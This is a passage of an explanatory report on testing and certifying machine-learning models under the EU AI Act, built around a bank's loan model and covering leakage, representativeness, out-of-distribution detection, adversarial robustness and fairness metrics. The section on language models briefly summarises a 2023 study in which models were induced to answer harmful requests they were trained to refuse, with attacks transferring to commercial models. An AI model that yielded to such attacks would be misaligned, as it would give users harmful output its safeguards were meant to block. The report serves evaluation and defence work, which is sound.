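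The bank could make several mistakes of this kind. Duplicate applications could end up in both the training and the test data. A field such as "number of payment reminders" would predict default very well, but it is empty when somebody applies. If the bank split ten years of loans at random, the model would learn from the 2020 recession and then be tested on loans from 2019. Even routine preparation can leak information, for example if developers use the whole dataset to choose the most useful fields before they split the data.

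Some leaks are easy to find. For example, if a model is almost perfect using only one field, that field may be leaking the answer. Other leaks are subtle, and an auditor who receives only a finished test set may be unable to detect them. Nessler and colleagues therefore want testers to draw the sample after training has ended and to keep it from both the engineers and the model. They reject fixed test sets for certification because nobody could ever rule out that information from such a set had influenced training.

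In July, NIST (2026) launched a voluntary testing programme that takes a different approach. It runs developers' models on hidden data in a closed environment, which reduces the risk of contamination and lets developers compare results on common data. The drawback for certification is that a shared dataset cannot match every provider's application domain. The bank, for example, needs a sample of its own applicants.

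### A domain defined in words

Article 10(3) of the AI Act requires test data to be "sufficiently representative". The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended other paragraphs of Article 10 in July 2026, but not this one. Nessler and colleagues consider the phrase meaningless unless testers draw the data at random from a well-defined distribution after training. Schweighofer and colleagues likewise treat a sample as representative if testers drew it independently and at random according to the domain definition.

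This makes representativeness testable, but the difficulty is now in defining the application domain. Schweighofer and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can fully formalise the definition mathematically and that readers will interpret it slightly differently. Their solution is the "average informed user", modelled on the average consumer whose expectations courts consider in product liability cases. The true application domain is then whatever reasonably informed people, taken together, understand the definition to mean.

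Small differences in interpretation could change whether the loan model passes. If the definition tells testers to sample "recent applicants", one tester might use the past year, when 10% of applicants were self-employed, and expect an accuracy of 92%. Another might use the weeks since the bank began advertising to small businesses, when 40% of applicants were self-employed, and expect 86%. With thousands of applications each, the first could report a tiny p-value and the second a clear failure, but neither result would reflect the uncertainty about what "recent" means.

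The legal analogy helps only partly. A court waits until a dispute has arisen over a particular product and injury to decide what an average consumer would have understood, whereas a tester needs the answer before sampling the first application. The people who count as informed may also disagree for good reasons, since a loan officer and a consumer advocate could have different ideas of whom the model is for.

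The bank can avoid much of this by making its sampling instructions almost mechanical, such as telling testers to take the log of all applications received between 1 January and 30 June and select 1,000 by random number. Two testers would then sample from the same list. The certificate would strictly cover only the applicants of those six months, so the bank would need a separate argument that next year's applicants will be similar. A maker of driverless cars has no log of every situation its cars could meet, so it depends much more on the wording of its instructions.

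A certifier could at least measure the disagreement before testing the model. It could give the definition to several teams, have each draw a sample independently, and compare the samples. If 10% of the applicants in one sample were self-employed and 40% in another, the bank would have to rewrite the definition before the test.

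## How is robustness to unfamiliar inputs assessed?

Testing a model on a sample from the application domain measures its performance on ordinary applications. But some applicants fill in forms wrongly, earn money in other currencies or do kinds of work that did not exist when the bank collected its data. Schweighofer and colleagues define robustness as keeping a certain level of performance when inputs deviate from the application domain. Many deviations are accidental, but some are deliberate attacks, which require different tests.

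### What Article 15 leaves open

The European Commission's *Article 15*, an online copy of the AI Act's rule, requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of robustness and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. They must also be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, which providers may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. If a system keeps learning after release, its developers must limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. The bank could create such a loop by retraining its model only on borrowers the model had approved.

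The article does not define robustness or give a metric or threshold for it. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) point out in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that it does not define "consistently" or "lifecycle" either.

*Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) proposes that providers specify which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand, so that the duty can be tested. It compares two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers tried six kinds of attack on a kidney cancer model. In the other, researchers trained a tuberculosis model on X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on American X-rays. Both teams were testing robustness, but a hospital would learn little about one risk from a test of the other.

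The gap is older than the AI Act. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues found in *How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) that the road vehicle standard ISO/PAS 21448 considered unknown scenarios but set no strict criteria for unfamiliar inputs. The European robustness standard is still unfinished, and the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (May 2026) mention guidelines on the high-risk requirements themselves only as future work. For now, the bank has to write its own robustness requirement, and a certifier has to judge whether it is reasonable.

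### Stress tests

Testers can assess robustness by damaging the inputs on purpose. Researchers often do this with ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five levels of severity to photographs from the ImageNet collection. A tester of the loan model could delete fields, move decimal points or put annual incomes in the box for monthly income. Such damage doesn't change who repaid, so the tester can reuse the known outcomes.

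Testers usually report how far performance drops compared with undamaged inputs, but the drop can mislead if they pick the wrong metric. Suppose a tester multiplies every income by 12, and the model then approves almost everybody. With the 92% repayment rate assumed earlier, the model's accuracy hardly changes, so it looks robust. But wrong approvals rise to about 8% of applications, four times the bank's limit.

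Testers can also collect new data. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) describes a second ImageNet test set, built by following the original procedure as closely as possible. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new set. In the same experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, it was 3 to 15 points lower. The paper concludes that the new images were slightly harder, and that developers had not tuned their models to the old test set. The ranking of the models hardly changed, which is reassuring for anyone choosing between them. But a certifier applies a fixed threshold, and the loan model is only two points above its threshold, so a similar drop would make it fail.

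Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) show in *LAION-C* that the huge image collections now used for training already contain noise and blur like ImageNet-C's, so a good score on ImageNet-C may mean only that the model saw such images in training. They designed six stranger distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures or covering it with stickers, and tested 58 models. One large model recognised 99.8% of undistorted images but only 45% of the mosaics and 25% of the stickered images. People also found the distorted images hard. The best models matched or beat the best of 19 participants, and models released since then may do better.

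Li and colleagues then trained the same model on the new distortions, and its scores rose to 81% and 67%. A provider that knew a certifier's stress tests in advance could also train its model on them, and the results would no longer show how the model performs on unfamiliar inputs. A certifier should therefore keep at least some of the distortions secret until the test.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

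The model doesn't have to handle every strange application if the bank can recognise such applications in time and deal with them differently. This is the purpose of out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. Schweighofer and colleagues define the OOD inputs as the set

O = {x : p(x) ≤ ε}

As before, p(x) describes how common an input is, and nobody knows it exactly. Someone also has to choose the small cut-off ε. A rare input can still be easy to decide, such as a loan application from a millionaire who wants to borrow €1,000.

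There are four main families of detection methods:

- Classification-based methods use the output of a classifier, for example by flagging applications on which the loan model is unsure. This can fail badly with a model that adds up weighted items, because an absurdly high income pushes the total further from the cut-off and makes the model look more certain.
- Density-based methods fit a probability distribution to ordinary applications and flag those that it makes very unlikely.
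- Distance-based methods flag applications that are far from the typical ones in the training data.
- Reconstruction-based methods train a network to compress ordinary applications and restore them, then flag any application that it restores badly.

No method for detecting unfamiliar inputs is best everywhere. In the 17-domain comparison in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026), Mahalanobis, a distance-based method, had the best average result but failed on ImageNet. NegLabel had the best worst-case result but still did badly on CIFAR-100 and handwritten digits. A good published score is therefore weak evidence that a detector will work on loan applications.

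Schweighofer and colleagues require the provider to name the abnormal scenarios and define them in much the same way as the application domain. Testers then sample data from each scenario. The provider fixes the alarm threshold on separate validation data before anyone measures detection on the test data.

Suppose the bank names two scenarios. In one, applicants enter their annual income as monthly income. In the other, they enter an income in Polish złoty, at roughly four to the euro, as if it were in euros. The bank requires the detector to flag more than 90% of applications in each scenario and fewer than 5% of ordinary ones. It sets the threshold so that the detector flags 3% of 2,000 ordinary validation applications. The tester then draws new samples:

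| Test sample | Applications | Flagged | Rate | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary applications | 1,000 | 31 | 3.1% false alarms | Pass |
| Annual income entered as monthly | 200 | 192 | 96% detected | Pass |
| Income in złoty | 200 | 122 | 61% detected | Fail |

With 200 applications, the detector needs 188 correct flags to show at the 5% level that it catches more than 90%, the same number the model needed in the accuracy test. The złoty scenario is harder because the form doesn't record currency, so an income of 8,000 złoty a month (about €1,900) looks like that of a well-paid Austrian. This fits the finding in *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) that OOD methods help noticeably with inputs far from the training data but only marginally with those close to it. The bank could lower its threshold, but it would flag more people who really are well paid and would need fresh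 test data. Adding a currency field would be a better solution.

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when abnormal inputs are rare. If 10 of the bank's 1,000 monthly applications contain an annual income by mistake, the detector will catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 31 ordinary applications, so only about one alert in four will be justified.

The scenario data must also be unfamiliar to the model. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a test whose supposedly unfamiliar class was in the training data. The detector correctly treated this class as familiar but was marked wrong, which reversed the reported result. An audit of 24 standard benchmark pairs found no sign that combining separate datasets in the usual way causes this overlap. The risk is greater when testers construct scenarios close to the training data, as a certifier of loan models would have to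 do.

### What happens after an alert

Schweighofer and colleagues also require a fallback procedure for flagged inputs. A self-driving car might warn the driver and hand over control. The bank could send flagged applications to a loan officer.

A written procedure is not enough, because the officer may be no better than the model at judging an unusual application. Officers who find that three in four alerts are false alarms may also stop looking closely. A certifier can test for both problems by putting flagged applications with known outcomes through the bank's normal process and counting the officers' mistakes. Refusing every flagged application would be simpler, but most of the people refused would be ordinary applicants whom the model could have assessed.

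The certificate should also state whether the 90% requirement applies to the model alone or to the model and the loan officers together. Otherwise, the bank could raise the model's score by sending more of the difficult cases to its staff.

### Scenarios that nobody named

Passing the test for annual incomes supports a conclusion only about applications with that mistake, because the tester sampled only from those. The tester can't draw a random sample of all unfamiliar applications, because the set O contains everything that is rare in the application domain, including things nobody has thought of, and there is no list of these. A detector that responds to unusually large incomes could easily miss a new kind of job contract with ordinary pay.

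A certifier can get some evidence by inventing scenarios and keeping them secret from the provider. Suppose the detector passes all ten secret scenarios. If these were a random sample of all possible scenarios, the certifier could conclude with 95% confidence only that the detector fails on no more than about 26% of them. But the sample is not random, because the certifier's staff made up the scenarios. The certificate should therefore list the scenarios the detector passed and not claim that the detector recognises unfamiliar inputs in general.

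### Estimating uncertainty

Another safeguard is to estimate how uncertain each prediction is. There are two main kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the data. Two loan applicants with identical forms may have different luck, and the bank could not predict which of them will default even if it had data on more past loans. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. If the training data include few farmers, for example, more data on farmers would reduce it.

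A deep ensemble estimates both. The developers train several neural networks on the same task from different random starting points and compare their predictions. They measure uncertainty as entropy, H, which for a yes-or-no outcome is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit when the chances are even. With M networks, where pₘ is the prediction of network m and p̄ is the average prediction,

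H(p̄) = (1/M) Σ H(pₘ) + disagreement

The left side is the total uncertainty. The average entropy of the individual networks estimates the aleatoric part, and the disagreement between them estimates the epistemic part.

Suppose four networks each give one applicant a 50% chance of defaulting. The total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. For a second applicant, two networks predict a 5% chance and two predict 95%. The average is still 50% and the total uncertainty is still 1 bit, but each network's prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits. That part is aleatoric, and the remaining 0.71 bits are epistemic. More data on similar borrowers could reduce the uncertainty about the second applicant, but probably not about the first.

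Schweighofer and colleagues report that deep ensembles perform very well in practice, although training and running several networks takes a lot of computation. Researchers still disagree about how well such entropy measures behave in different settings. Because the networks learn from the same data, they can also make the same mistake. If the bank has no past borrowers over 60, all four networks might extend the same trend to a 75-year-old and agree without data to support their prediction.

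Testers can't observe the true uncertainty of a prediction, so they check whether the estimates are useful. In selective prediction, the model decides only the cases with the lowest estimated uncertainty. The model got 80 of the bank's 1,000 test applications wrong. If the bank refers the 100 most uncertain applications to loan officers, and these include 40 of the errors, the model's error rate on the other 900 falls from 8% to 4.4%. If the uncertainty estimates were worthless, the 100 referrals would include only about eight errors and the rate would stay at about 8%.

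Repeating this for every possible number of referrals produces a risk-coverage curve, which plots the error rate against the share of cases that the model decides. A more accurate model tends to have a better curve regardless of how good its uncertainty estimates are. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) therefore uses a version of the area under the curve that corrects for accuracy. It tests models on corrupted images, artistic renditions and naturally difficult photographs, and holds back another dataset as a further check.

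The bank needs to test both selective prediction and OOD detection, because a good result on the first doesn't replace a test of the second. According to studies cited in *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026), methods optimised for OOD detection generally do less well at spotting a model's own errors. The loan model may be uncertain about an ordinary borderline applicant but confident about somebody paid in złoty.

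### Do the estimates hold up under shift?

Recent evidence is more encouraging than older results, but it comes mostly from images and concerns calibration, which is only part of the problem. A model is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the applicants to whom it gives an 80% chance of repaying do repay. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) compares older and newer image models on ImageNet-V2, a second ImageNet test set that researchers collected in 2019. The older models had a higher calibration error on it than on the original test set, while the newer models' error was 2.2 to 3.7 percentage points lower.

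That doesn't necessarily mean the newer models recognise when an image is unfamiliar. If a model is right 85% of the time but reports only 78% confidence, a shift that cuts its accuracy to 78% will make it perfectly calibrated on average without any change in its confidence.

Good calibration also doesn't guarantee useful referrals. If 92% of applicants repay, a loan model that gives everyone a 92% chance of repaying is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the bank decide whom to refer. A certifier would learn more by repeating the selective prediction test on applications from a different year or region and checking whether the 100 most uncertain cases still include about half the errors.

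## How is robustness to deliberate attack assessed, and what can be proved?

Most strange loan applications are accidents, but an attacker deliberately searches for changes that make the model fail. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that a model gets it wrong. In a standard illustration, a classifier labels a photograph of a pig "airliner" after changes too small to see. Two research groups found the problem independently in the early 2010s (Brau, Piras and colleagues, *Lipschitz Thinking*, 2026), and it affects a great many trained networks.

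Schweighofer and colleagues write the attacker's task as

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original input, y is the correct answer and δ is the change to the input. As before, L is the penalty for a mistake. The attacker looks for the change that increases the penalty most, among changes whose size ‖δ‖ is at most ε.

A digital image stores the red, green and blue of each pixel as values from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A common limit on the attacker's changes is 8/255, which allows every value to move by up to eight of the original steps. People rarely notice such a change. Other tests instead limit the overall distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which allows a large change to a few values or a tiny change to all of them.

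Keeping a model secret is a weak defence, because adversarial examples that fool one model often fool others trained on the same data. A fraudster without access to the bank's model could build a rough copy and test attacks on that.

### The certifier's three steps

The AI Act sets no figure for resistance to attack, so a certifier needs its own procedure. Schweighofer and colleagues start by identifying the plausible attacks and choosing a meaningful way to measure their size. Measuring size is harder for loan applications than for images, because €500 of extra income and a switch from "self-employed" to "salaried" have no common unit. One option is to measure how difficult it would be to get each false statement past the bank's checks.

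The certifier then considers which defences are feasible. The bank could ask for payslips, which would make income harder to overstate. It could also use adversarial training, in which developers attack the model with altered inputs while training it to give the right answers.

Finally, testers attack the model with current algorithms that suit the application and model type. If the bank has added a defence, they also measure how much it improves robustness. Schweighofer and colleagues leave some threats to future work, including tampering with training data and extracting private records from a model, so a certificate based on these three steps would not cover them.

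### Why surviving an attack proves little

Suppose the bank's model decides 920 of 1,000 applications correctly, and testers then attack those 920 and flip 150 of the decisions. The model's tested robust accuracy is 77%, because 770 of the 1,000 decisions were correct and survived the attack. The true figure for these applications may be lower, since a better attack might flip some of the 770. It can't be higher, because the testers have a counterexample for each of the 150. An attack test can therefore show that a model fails a robustness requirement, but not that it passes.

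With a larger random sample of test cases, the certifier could estimate more precisely how often this attack succeeds, but would learn nothing about an attack that nobody has tried.

Defences have a poor record against new attacks. *Position* (Cullen, Montague et al., 2025) describes a cycle in which adversarial training stopped one-step attacks, researchers developed multi-step attacks, defensive distillation countered those, and further attacks defeated it. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that Croce and Hein retested more than 50 defended models with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attack methods. They often found that the original tests had overstated robustness by more than 10 percentage points.

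RobustBench, a public leaderboard, now uses AutoAttack to compare models on equal terms. It also invites adaptive attacks, which researchers design against a particular defence, because developers could otherwise tune their defences to the standard test. A certifier should likewise use both standard and adaptive attacks. Its testers need full details of the bank's defence and enough time to work out how to defeat it. The certificate should list the attacks they tried and the date of testing.

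### Proving that a decision cannot change

The alternative is to prove mathematically that no change within the limit can alter the model's output. Researchers call this certified robustness, although it need not involve a certifier. *LiST* (2026) states how the two kinds of evidence fit together:

proved robust accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ tested robust accuracy

If the bank could prove that 600 of the 1,000 decisions were both correct and safe from any change within the limit, the true share would lie between 60% and 77%. The bank would not know whether the other 170 decisions that survived the attack were safe from every such change. If the requirement were 70%, the bank could not tell whether the model met it.

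For a very simple loan model, robustness can be proved with arithmetic. Suppose the model gives 1 point for every €100 of monthly income, subtracts 2 points for every €100 of monthly debt repayments, and approves anyone with at least 10 points. An applicant who reports an income of €2,600 and repayments of €700 gets 12 points. The bank's checks might miss up to €100 of overstated income and €40 of understated repayments. In the worst case, the true figures would give 25 − 14.8 = 10.2 points, so no misstatement within those limits could have changed the decision. If the checks might miss €100 of understated repayments instead of €40, the worst case would be 9 points, which is below the approval threshold, and the proof would fail.

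The worst combination of changes is much harder to find in a neural network because it has many layers. Exact verification either proves that no change within the limit alters the answer or produces one that does. The problem is NP-complete for common networks, so in practice the computing time can increase extremely fast as networks grow. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter reported in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) that no exact method had scaled beyond networks with about 100,000 activations (the intermediate values a network computes).

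Approximate verification is faster. One method calculates the range of values that each layer could produce and uses it to calculate the next layer's range. The method never verifies an unsafe decision as safe, but it may fail to verify some safe ones because the ranges include combinations of values that could never occur.

Developers can also design a network so that it amplifies input changes by at most a known factor, its Lipschitz constant. If the factor is 1 and the top answer scores 0.6 higher than the second, no input change smaller than 0.6/√2, or about 0.42, can alter the answer. Checking this takes a single run of the model, but the constraint makes accurate models harder to train.

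### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing works with almost any model because it needs only the model's outputs. The method makes many copies of an input and adds normally distributed random noise, with standard deviation σ, to every value in each copy. The original model classifies the noisy copies, and the most common answer becomes the answer of a new, "smoothed" model.

If an attacker changes the input slightly, the whole cloud of noisy copies moves slightly too. The new cloud overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote can't change much. Cohen and colleagues worked out exactly how far the attacker can go. If the original model gives the winning answer to a noisy copy with probability p, the smoothed model keeps that answer for every change smaller than

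R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable falls below with probability p. At p = 0.5 it is 0, so a tied vote gives no protection. At p = 0.99 it is about 2.33, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16.

The formula comes from the worst possible model. After a change of size d, the winning answer's share of the vote could fall to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ), but no lower. In this example, a change of 1.0 could reduce the share from 99% to about 63%, which still wins. A change of 1.16 could reduce it to 50%, where the guarantee ends. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can guarantee a larger radius from p alone.

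The proved radius of 1.16 is small because it covers the entire image, with each colour value measured on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker could use it to change ten colour values by about 94 steps out of 255 each, or 1,000 values by about 9 steps each. Spread evenly over all 150,528 colour values in a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it would change each by less than one step. The 8/255 limit would allow a total distance of about 12 on the same photograph, roughly ten times the proved radius.

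The exact value of p is unknown, so the method estimates it from the votes and uses a cautious lower limit. Even if every noisy copy received the same answer, it would take 688 copies to show with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies, which took 110 seconds per ImageNet photograph. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of this sampling with a calculation and is nearly ten times faster. The original formula is still in use, for example in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026).

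The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model, so it does not hold if the provider deploys the original model to save computing time. The smoothed model also declines to answer when the vote is too close. Attackers may be able to force this, which would not produce a wrong answer but could overload the provider's staff with cases to decide by hand.

Adding more noise makes it possible to prove robustness over larger distances, but it also obscures the input. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, ordinary accuracy fell from 67% at σ = 0.25 to 44% at σ = 1.0.

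### How large is the gap?

The best current figures come from image recognition. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compiles RobustBench results for 186 models trained to resist attack. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports the proved accuracy of networks with a limited Lipschitz constant. The CIFAR-10 image dataset has ten categories, and ImageNet has 1,000.

| Images | Limit on the change | Evidence | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Source |
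|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per value | Tested | 93.6% | 75.3% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per value | Tested | 78.8% | 62.1% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance 0.5 | Tested | 95.5% | 87.3% | Bunzel |
| CIFAR-10 | Distance 0.42 | Proved | 92.7% | 55.8% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Distance 1.0 | Proved | 41.0% | 22.4% | Hu and colleagues |
| ImageNet | Distance 1.0 | Proved with 99.9% confidence | 57% | 37% | Cohen and colleagues |

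The two CIFAR-10 results for overall distance allow the fairest comparison. The tested figure is more than 30 points above the proved one, even though the proof covers smaller changes. Some of that gap may come from undiscovered attacks, and some from proof methods that underestimate robustness. The figures also come from different models, so they don't give both an upper and a lower limit on the robustness of either one.

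On ImageNet, the smoothing result from 2019 is still well above the 2026 result for networks with a limited Lipschitz constant. Smoothing can give a false guarantee, with a probability of at most 0.1% per image here, while the Lipschitz method has no such risk. A certifier that already accepts a 5% risk in accuracy tests could reasonably accept 0.1%.

When Bunzel compiled the figures in July 2026, the newest model on RobustBench was from 2024. The tested records may therefore understate what developers can now achieve, and may also overstate how robust the listed models are, since attacks have had two more years to improve.

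Making a model robust also lowers its accuracy on unaltered inputs. The most robust CIFAR-10 model under the 8/255 limit classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, while the best ordinary model classifies 99.5% correctly. Some of this gap is due to differences in design. When Bunzel compared each robust model with an ordinary one of the same or a similar design, the average loss was between 3.5 and 17.5 percentage points, depending on the test. These losses may not carry over to loan data, but even the smallest would take the bank's model below 90%.

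### Do small distances matter?

The most basic objection to all these figures is that real attackers don't have to keep their changes small. Someone trying to get a forbidden image past a filter can rotate or crop it, which changes nearly every pixel value but leaves the content recognisable. Cullen and colleagues point out that the usual distance limits are unlikely to cover rotations and shifts. They argue that today's proofs may offer "more security theater than actual security" if users take the word "guarantee" at face value.

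They also point out that a proof concerns the input the model receives, which an attacker may already have altered. If a fraudster invents a well-paid job, the bank could correctly prove that small changes to the application would not affect the approval, and still lose its money. Publishing the proofs could even help attackers, because each one shows them which changes are not worth trying.

A proof shows that a decision is stable, not that it is right. A model that approves everybody would have a proved robust accuracy of 92% at any distance, far above the records in the table, so the bank still needs its limit on wrong approvals.

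Loan applicants can change the information a model receives by lying or by improving their finances. An applicant who pays off a credit card before applying has become a better risk, and the model's decision ought to reflect that. Requiring that small changes never affect the decision would penalise this applicant. The certifier should require stability only against changes that leave the chance of repayment the same, such as overstating income.

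The simple points calculation was based on what the bank's checks could miss in each item, which suggests a more useful limit for the bank than distance. The limits can differ between applicants, because a salaried worker's payslips may be easier to verify than a self-employed person's accounts. They can also be zero for facts that the bank confirms independently. Random noise would fit less well, because there is no sensible way to add a small amount of it to a category such as "salaried". No such proof would cover large lies, which the bank would have to catch by checking documents.

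Small-distance proofs make more sense where inputs vary slightly without anyone intending it. Vidot, Gabreau and colleagues (2021), in *Certification of embedded systems based on Machine Learning*, consider them for aviation, where a system must work safely under all foreseeable conditions. For example, a camera that helps a pilot find the runway will always have some noise. If an engineer can state how much noise there is, a proof could show that it never changes the system's output.

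### Attacks on language models

Language models are harder to assess because a small change to a text has no obvious definition. The number of words changed is a poor measure, since replacing one word can reverse a meaning that a complete rewrite could preserve. A chatbot also has no fixed purpose, so testers have to decide which outputs count as failures.

Schweighofer and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Zou and colleagues, who got language models to answer harmful requests they had been trained to refuse. Attacks developed on small, openly available models also worked on large commercial ones whose internal workings were secret. The study doesn't measure how often attacks succeed against today's models, which have different safeguards. *Auto-ART* summarises another study, of agents, which are models that act through other software. That study found systematic failures in how agents interpret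 images and use tools when someone manipulates their inputs.

Proofs for language models lag behind those for image classifiers. Most language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention. Standard attention has no fixed limit on how much it can amplify a change in its input, so the Lipschitz method doesn't apply directly. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with proofs that cover input changes comparable in size to those covered for other image networks.

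Smoothing can still work when the task is narrow. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to a language model used to detect intruders in network traffic. Attacks changed between 0% and 8.6% of previously correct answers. On the dataset where no attack succeeded, the proved accuracy was 70%. Part of the gap between those two results arises because the 70% is a share of all inputs, including those the detector got wrong or declined to classify. The attack results are also fairly weak evidence of safety, because the testers had developed the attacks against a different model, not the smoothed detector.

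## How is fairness turned into a pass-or-fail test?

A certifier can test fairness much as they test accuracy, by choosing a measure, setting a limit and drawing a sample. But there are several reasonable measures of fairness, and the same model can pass one and fail another.

### Five measures

Suppose the bank wants to show that its model treats two groups, such as men and women, fairly. In the formulas below, ŷ = 1 means the model approves an applicant, and y = 1 means the applicant is creditworthy (would repay).

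- **Statistical parity:** both groups have the same approval rate.
  P(ŷ = 1 | group 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | group 2)
- **Equal opportunity:** creditworthy applicants have the same approval rate in both groups.
  P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, group 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, group 2)
- **Equalised odds:** equal opportunity holds, and so does the same condition for applicants who would default (y = 0).
- **Predictive parity:** approvals are equally likely to be right in both groups.
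  P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, group 1) = P(y = 1 | ŷ = 1, group 2)
- **Individual fairness:** similar applicants get similar treatment, whatever their group.
  D(M(x), M(x′)) ≤ d(x, x′)

The last formula comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). M(x) gives applicant x's chances of approval and refusal, D measures how much two applicants' chances differ, and d measures how different the applicants are for the purpose of lending. If d is 0.1 for two applicants, their chances of approval may differ by at most 10 percentage points.

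Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed equal opportunity and equalised odds in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) because they were dissatisfied with statistical parity. A bank could achieve parity by choosing carefully among applicants in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates matched. Parity also rules out a model that predicts repayment perfectly whenever the groups repay at different rates.

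Deleting the applicant's sex from the form, which Hardt and colleagues call "fairness through unawareness," is ineffective in their view because a model can often infer the missing characteristic from other fields. Part-time work, for example, could partly indicate sex.

### One model, two verdicts

Suppose 1,000 people apply from each group, and 600 in group 1 and 400 in group 2 are creditworthy. These shares are much lower than the 92% assumed earlier, which makes the conflict easier to see. In both groups, the model approves 90% of the creditworthy applicants and 10% of the others.

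In group 1, the model approves 540 creditworthy applicants and 40 others, an approval rate of 58%. In group 2, it approves 360 creditworthy applicants and 60 others, a rate of 42%. The model satisfies equalised odds exactly and classifies 90% of applicants in each group correctly. But the approval rates are 16 points apart, with a ratio of 0.72. The model also fails predictive parity, since 93% of its approvals are correct in group 1 and only 86% in group 2.

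The ratio of 0.72 would fail the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb for hiring under which a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. A perfect model would have an even lower ratio, 0.67, because it would approve 60% of group 1 and 40% of group 2.

A bank can also pass under the rule while refusing one group four times as often as another. If it approves 80% of one group and 95% of the other, it refuses 20% and 5%, but the ratio of approval rates is 0.84, which is high enough to pass.

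The rule's legal position is also weakening. It is part of the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. In June, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) said the guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of civil rights law. According to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, the federal employment regulator sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, for review. In July, the National Law Review reported that the official agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) points out that employers would still be liable for policies that disproportionately harm a protected group if the guidelines were rescinded. The rule never legally bound an Austrian lender, which could use it only as a convention.

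### Why the measures conflict

The bank can't fix the example by building a slightly better model. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a single equation connects the quantities. In terms of loans, it is

w = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the share of a group that is creditworthy, c the share of creditworthy applicants whom the model approves, w the share of uncreditworthy applicants whom it approves, and v the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy. If p differs between the groups and v is the same, c and w can't both be the same unless the model approves no uncreditworthy applicants or no creditworthy ones. To raise v to 93% in group 2 while still approving 90% of its creditworthy applicants, the bank would have to approve only 4.4% of its uncreditworthy applicants, against 10% in group 1. The model would then still meet equal opportunity, because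 c is the same in both groups, but it would fail equalised odds, because w differs.

This mathematics was behind a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that high-risk ratings were equally reliable for both groups. In Chouldechova's sample of 6,150 defendants, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Because those rates differ so much, ProPublica's and Northpointe's figures could both be correct.

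Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for models that give probabilities. They considered three conditions: the model is well calibrated within each group, creditworthy applicants get the same average score in both groups, and so do the others. Call these two averages s₁ and s₀. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its share of creditworthy applicants, so

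p = p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀, which rearranges to p/(1 − p) = s₀/(1 − s₁)

The right-hand side is the same for both groups, but the left-hand side is 1.5 for group 1 and 0.67 for group 2. The three conditions can therefore hold together only if the groups have equal shares of creditworthy applicants or if the model predicts perfectly (s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0, which makes the division impossible).

Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the conditions can hold approximately only if the data come close to one of these two cases, and how close depends on the limits. In the loan example, a certifier who allowed gaps of up to 10 points would pass the model on both equalised odds and predictive parity. With a limit of five points, the model would fail predictive parity. A certifier can still use several measures, but the theorems mean that tight limits on all of them may be impossible for any realistic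 model to meet.

### Choosing the measure and the limit

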